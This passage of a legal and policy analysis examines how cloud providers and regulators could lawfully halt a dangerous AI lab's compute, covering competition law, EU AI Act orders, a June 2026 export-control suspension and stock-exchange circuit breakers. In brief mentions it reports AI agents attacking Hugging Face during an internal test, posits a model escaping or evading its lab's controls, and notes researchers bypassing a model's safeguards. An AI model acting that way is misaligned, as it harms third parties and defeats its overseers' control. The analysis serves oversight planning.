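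A provider that suspended a lab because it disapproved of the lab's model would find the suspension harder to justify. In *Hilti v Commission* (1991), a nail-gun maker tried to keep other companies' nails out of its guns, claiming the nails were unsafe. The court noted that the UK already had safety laws and authorities to enforce them, and that Hilti had not asked those authorities to act. The European Commission draws the general rule that a dominant company may not take it upon itself to remove products it considers, "rightly or wrongly", to be dangerous. It does allow defenses based on genuine public-interest aims, which companies can support with legislation, official guidance or impartial technical standards. A provider would therefore do better to apply an outside safety standard than its own.

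If a dominant provider wrote the rules, it would also face an objection under *European Superleague*. A company that both regulates a market and competes in it needs transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria. Without them, using the rules to exclude a competitor can be an abuse by its very nature, and according to the guidelines such conduct is very unlikely to be justified.

### Emergency measures

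The EU and the UK both adjusted their competition rules quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. On April 8, 2020, four weeks after the World Health Organization declared the pandemic, the European Commission published a temporary framework for companies working together to prevent shortages. Under the framework, temporary cooperation might raise no concerns, or would not be an enforcement priority, if it was objectively necessary to increase output and went no further than strictly necessary. Companies had to document what they shared and agreed.

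On the same day, the Commission sent a comfort letter to Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug makers, about a plan to increase supplies of hospital medicines. In a comfort letter, the Commission says that it sees no competition problem with a plan, but the letter does not bind national courts. The Commission withdrew the framework in October 2022. The framework focused on increasing output, so it is a poor model for cutting off a lab, though its limits on time and scope could be useful.

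Under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can also formally decide that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, either because the agreement does not restrict competition or because it meets the four conditions. It can do so only if the EU's public interest requires it and after consulting national authorities, and it appears never to have used this power. National courts may not contradict such a decision, so it would protect providers much better than a comfort letter.

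A UK minister can go further by excluding an agreement from the ban in the Competition Act for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". On March 19, 2020, the government said it would relax the rules for supermarkets, and eight days later it made an order letting them coordinate opening hours, staff, stock and limits on how much each customer could buy. The supermarkets could not share information about costs or prices, and they had to notify the government of their agreements. The order also covered agreements going back to March 1.

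This power could suit a joint halt well because it can cover an agreement to restrict supply, as the purchase limits show, and a minister can protect an agreement that companies have already made. Providers could therefore act before receiving an order, but doing so without a firm promise of one would be a serious risk. The order also would not protect them from claims under EU or US law.

Neither government appears to have publicly discussed using these powers for AI. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said on September 16, 2026, that the EU would invite the main labs to discuss how authorities could support their efforts to "pace the frontier". She gave no date and named no companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). The next day, the EU's antitrust chief said that competition in AI reduces risk (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says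 AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). That does not suggest much enthusiasm for a waiver. EU leaders plan to discuss AI again on February 5, 2027, but the Brussels Times article that gives the date, *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, mentions no competition measure.

### Orders under the EU AI Act

The Court of Justice explained in *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997) that Articles 101 and 102 apply only to what companies do on their own initiative. Companies do not violate the articles if national law requires the conduct or removes all possibility of competing. They remain responsible if officials merely encourage the conduct or leave companies room to decide.

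The EU AI Act lets the Commission impose such a requirement on a lab. If a general-purpose model poses a serious risk, the Commission can require its developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the Commission has since sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

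These orders are addressed to AI developers, which the Act calls "providers", and not to the companies that rent them computers. If the Commission ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model, OpenAI would not break competition law by obeying. The order would not protect Amazon and Microsoft if they then agreed to close OpenAI's accounts, because it would not require them to do so. Amazon would have a better defense if it stopped reselling the withdrawn model in the EU, because continuing to sell it could be illegal.

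The Act also covers few of the situations in which a joint halt might be most useful. Huijts points out that the Act generally excludes internal research models and testing before a product goes on sale. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so the Commission might not have been able to use the Act to stop them. An order to withdraw a model from the European market would also not stop the lab from training its successor elsewhere.

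An authority could protect compute providers only if it had legal power over them and ordered each one to suspend specified work. Each provider would still be responsible for anything it added, such as a longer suspension or a private understanding with a competitor about when to restore service.

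## Ways to reach every provider without an agreement among rivals

The main antitrust risk in a joint halt comes from competing providers making promises to one another. They can avoid making such promises if each acts on a signal from someone else, such as the lab, an evaluator or a government. They can also agree openly under a plan that a regulator has approved, as American stock exchanges do.

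### The lab orders the stop

A lab controls all its accounts, so its engineers can start shutting down its work at every provider within hours. They can also shut down the lab's own data centre, which no provider can reach. A provider that switches off machines at its customer's request isn't boycotting anyone. A court might still find an agreement between labs if the lab stopped because a rival lab had promised to do the same.

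This arrangement fails if the lab refuses to stop, has lost control of its accounts or doesn't recognise the danger. The lab may also miss something, as OpenAI did in July 2026, when it shut down a related model four days after the rest.

### Contracts with a suspension trigger

A lab that doubts its future judgment could consent to a halt in advance. Each of its supply contracts would include a clause requiring the provider to suspend service after a defined event, such as an evaluator's written finding that a model had escaped the lab's control. Unlike standard suspension clauses, this clause could apply even if the dangerous work was running on another provider's machines. The contracts could also specify who pays during the suspension and whether the lab may end the contract because of it.

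Providers could act within hours of the trigger. Each would make its promise to the lab, not to a competitor. A court could still infer an agreement among the providers if they had negotiated the clause together, or if one provider had to suspend service only after another had done so. The lab's consent would help the providers but might not prevent a lawsuit. In *Perma Life Mufflers v. International Parts* (1968), the Supreme Court let dealers sue over restrictions in contracts they had signed.

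The lab can weaken the arrangement by renegotiating the clause, disputing in court whether it was triggered, or renting from a new provider whose contract lacks the clause. It could guard against changing its mind by accepting a long notice period for any amendment and promising to put the clause in every new contract. No frontier lab appears to have disclosed such a clause.

### An evaluator that notifies every provider

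An independent evaluator could test the lab's models and send its findings to all the providers at once. Each provider would then decide alone whether to halt. Sending the findings would take minutes, but the decisions could take days, and only the providers that chose to act would stop their machines.

Suppose that each of the invented lab's three providers has a 70 percent chance of halting after a notice, and that their decisions are independent. The mass service falls below its minimum if A halts together with B or C, which has a probability of

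0.7 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.637

or about 64 percent. The probability that all three halt is only 34 percent. Providers that read the same evidence would probably tend to make the same choice, however. If they always made the same choice, both probabilities would be 70 percent. Convincing evidence can therefore do some of the work of an agreement.

The evaluator must not become the hub of a conspiracy among the providers. It can report what it found, but it should not tell one provider what another intends to do or propose a common date for restoring service. The arrangement can also fail if each provider waits for the others to act, or if the lab denies the evaluator access to the model.

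### Alaga and Schuett's four versions

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a similar scheme for labs in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model fails, its lab pauses work on that model and similar ones. Other labs are notified and pause work on similar models too. Researchers then investigate the danger and add safeguards, and the labs resume only after meeting set safety thresholds.

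Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead grades each by antitrust risk. The last column of the table shows how his reasoning would apply to providers.

| Version | How it works among labs | Felstead's grading for labs | Likely risk for providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Little concern | Little, if each provider decides alone |
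| Pausing agreement | Labs sign a contract to commission tests, notify one another and pause | Considerable risk of per se treatment | High for an open-ended halt, lower for a short one during an attack |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab contracts separately with one auditor and pauses if its own or another lab's model fails | Intermediate, with an argument for the rule of reason | Lower than for labs, if the halted lab has consented and the providers promise one another nothing |
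| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation obliges labs to pause | No violation | No violation for what the law requires of each provider |

A public commitment can still count as voluntary. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead thinks that OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but that assisting the project would presumably need the other company's consent and might therefore create an agreement. A provider could likewise announce that it will suspend any lab that fails a published test. The provider would no longer be acting independently if it arranged with a competitor how to carry out the policy.

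Felstead is concerned that under a mutual auditor, one lab's failed test also makes other labs pause, which resembles an agreement to limit output. Providers can avoid this problem by suspending only the lab that failed. Each provider remains free to rent the idle machines to other customers. But the suspended lab could still call the suspension a boycott if the providers had jointly hired the auditor and promised one another to obey it.

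Felstead also suggests that the auditor might qualify as a standards development organisation, whose standard-setting work courts must judge under the rule of reason. That would help the auditor more than the providers, because the statute's definition excludes companies that take part in such an organisation.

### The public order of June 2026

A government can order a lab to stop, or order each provider to stop serving it. The suspension of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 is the best available test of an order to a lab.

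Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5, for cyber defence. Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised concerns with senior officials. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12.

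Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, it required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

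The clouds that sold the models followed Anthropic's lead in suspending access. According to the copy of AWS's notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions. AWS posted the notice at 9:26 p.m. Eastern, about four hours after Anthropic received the letter. Microsoft's GitHub suspended Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant the same day, citing Anthropic's announcement (GitHub, 2026). Vercel, a smaller reseller, instead cited the government's directive in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*.

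Google left less of a public record. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable 5's arrival on June 9 but no suspension. But Anthropic promised on June 30, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), to "re-enable access" on Google's cloud as well as Amazon's and Microsoft's, so Google had presumably suspended access too.

An order to one company therefore took a model off several competing clouds without requiring them to agree on anything. Each cloud could explain the timing by pointing to Anthropic's request. The speed depended partly on Anthropic's cooperation, but the clouds would have had a reason to stop even if Anthropic had refused, because export rules generally prohibit a company from servicing a controlled item when it knows that a violation is about to occur.

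The order did not require a full halt. Anthropic's other models kept running, and the letter restricted foreign access without prohibiting training. If the hypothetical lab received a similar order and could not sort its users by nationality, it would have to stop its mass service, but its American staff could continue the training run.

### Doubts about the June order

The department's authority was uncertain. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and three of its advisory opinions had concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that the letter targeted the models themselves instead of particular outputs, and that the department's export-control bureau had said that potential access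 was not a release. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Members of Congress also questioned whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice procedure in the 2018 Act (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

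Anthropic disputed the danger as well. It tested other models, including several less capable ones, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

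The department relaxed the order in stages. In a letter of June 26, it let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By June 30, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and the department withdrew the licence requirement that day. Amazon's cloud resumed service on July 1, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

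Amazon's part in these events suggests that a public order can still involve commercial interests, because Amazon is Anthropic's supplier, shareholder and competitor at once. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects genuine warnings to the government, but officials need their own technical staff to check such warnings before acting on them.

The order also cut off European customers with no warning and no appeal, as Birchall (2026) describes in *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'*. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that politicians in several countries responded by demanding AI models and data centres outside American control. If they succeed, future American orders will reach less of the world's compute.

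### How stock exchanges halt together

American stock exchanges compete to trade the same shares, so a halt on one exchange has much the same weakness as a single-provider halt. On July 8, 2015, a technical fault stopped trading on the New York Stock Exchange for about three and a half hours, but investors kept trading the shares listed there on other exchanges.

Securities exchanges can lawfully halt trading together because Congress put their cooperation under a regulator. Section 11A of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, added in 1975, lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) authorise or require them to act jointly. Under the SEC's Rule 608, exchanges can file a joint plan. The SEC publishes the plan for comment and approves it only if it finds it necessary or appropriate in the public interest. Every participating exchange must then comply with the plan.

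The exchanges wrote the Limit Up-Limit Down plan after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when some shares briefly traded for a penny. The SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012, and the exchanges began using it in April 2013. The plan keeps trading within a band around a reference price P, generally the share's average price over the previous five minutes:

P × (1 − b) ≤ trading price ≤ P × (1 + b)

Normally, b is 5 percent for large companies' shares priced above $3 and 10 percent for most other shares above $3. The bands are wider for cheaper shares, and for many shares they also widen near the end of the day.

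Suppose a large company's share has a reference price of $100. If the lowest offer to sell on any exchange falls to $95, traders have 15 seconds to buy or withdraw all the offers at that price. If they don't, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, and every other exchange must stop trading it too.

Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all shares. The exchanges first adopted them after the crash of October 1987, under rules that the SEC approves through Section 19(b) of the same Act. The current triggers depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7 percent stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15, but neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onward. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day.

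The 7 percent trigger halted trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The index had closed at about 2,972 on Friday, March 6, so the trigger for Monday was about 2,764. The index fell to that level within five minutes of the opening. Trading stopped again on March 12, 16 and 18, for 15 minutes each time. On March 16 the index ended the day down about 12 percent, just short of the next trigger.

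Regulatory supervision also protects the exchanges from antitrust claims. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exchange's fixed commissions, which would ordinarily have been illegal price fixing, were immune because the SEC had direct authority over them and had actively used it. The same reasoning probably applies to joint trading halts.

Approved plans can still work badly. On August 24, 2015, the Limit Up-Limit Down plan triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses in 471 securities. Many of the securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, and the pauses made it harder to keep the funds' prices in line with the value of their holdings. The exchanges later amended the plan.

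### What computing lacks

The exchanges' system depends on a licensing regulator. An exchange must register with the SEC and submit its rules, and the SEC can punish it for breaking them. A company needs no comparable federal licence to rent out AI chips, and no agency approves its suspension rules. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government approve a joint plan, but it does not create a standing regulator of cloud providers.

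Computing also has no single measured price like a stock index. Every exchange can see within moments that an index has fallen 7 percent, without having to judge whether the fall is dangerous. AI evaluators use different tests and can disagree about the results. In June, the government and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from evidence about the same technique.

Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposes to score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it. The scale could eventually provide a trigger for suspending a lab, although each score would still require judgment, and it does not cover models that escape a lab's control. The companies could probably agree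 on the scale itself, but agreeing to suspend every lab above a certain score would recreate the problem in *Radiant Burners*.

A trading halt also treats the exchanges equally, because all of them stop trading the same share and none can take orders from the others. The company that issued the share can carry on its business during the halt. A joint halt by compute providers cuts off the lab's business, and some of those providers may compete with the lab. Trading also resumes under fixed rules after a few minutes, whereas somebody must decide when a dangerous model is safe to restart.

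A regulator could still copy some of the procedure. It could require providers to submit a plan and publish the trigger. It could also appoint an official to make the finding and set an expiry time. Approval would take months, but a prepared halt could begin within minutes of the finding. Any private promise outside the approved plan, such as an understanding about who would get the lab's customers, would remain open to challenge. The plan could also fail if officials set the trigger too high or the lab moved to a provider abroad.

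### The five arrangements on the invented lab

Suppose a model used in the hypothetical lab's training run and mass service starts to evade the lab's controls. As before, A supplies 40 percent of the lab's capacity, B 25 percent and C 20 percent, and the lab owns the remaining 15 percent. The table assumes that everyone who must act does so and that the lab has not yet found replacement machines. The times are rough estimates.

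| Arrangement | Who decides | Likely speed | Large training run | Mass service | One running copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab stops all its sites | The lab | Hours | Stops | Stops | Stops, if the lab finds it |
| Each supply contract has a trigger | The lab in advance, then whoever determines that the trigger has occurred | Hours | Stops | 35 points short | Continues in the lab's own data centre |
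| An evaluator notifies each provider | A, B and C separately | Hours to days | Stops if A halts | Falls short if A and at least one other halt | Continues |
| A public authority orders the lab to stop | An official with the necessary power | Hours after the decision | Stops | Stops | Stops, if the lab obeys |
| A public authority orders A, B and C to stop | An official with the necessary power | Hours after the decision | Stops | 35 points short | Continues |
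| A, B and C follow an approved plan | The official named in the plan | Minutes to hours, after months of preparation | Stops | 35 points short | Continues |

The options differ mainly in how they deal with the lab's own data centre. Contracts could cover it only if the lab also promised to stop its own machines, and the lab might break that promise. An authority could order both the lab and its providers to stop. If the lab disobeyed, the providers would still remove 85 percent of its capacity.

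Having the trigger in A's contract matters more than having it in every provider's contract. If only A's contract lacked the trigger, the lab could continue either the mass service at full size or the training run with a smaller service, but it could do neither if only C's contract lacked it.

If A, B and C all halted, the lab could restore the mass service in just under 12 weeks by renting from new providers at the earlier rate of 3 points a week. A public order or an approved plan could cover new providers within the country. Supply contracts could cover them only if the lab kept its promise to include the trigger.

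The lab could combine two of the arrangements by making an evaluator's notice the trigger for suspension in every supply contract. The providers would no longer have to guess what their competitors would do, and each would have a contractual reason to suspend. But a mistaken notice would stop most of the lab's work and cost up to $164 million in revenue a day. The contracts could limit the loss by ending the suspension after 72 hours unless the evaluator renewed its finding.
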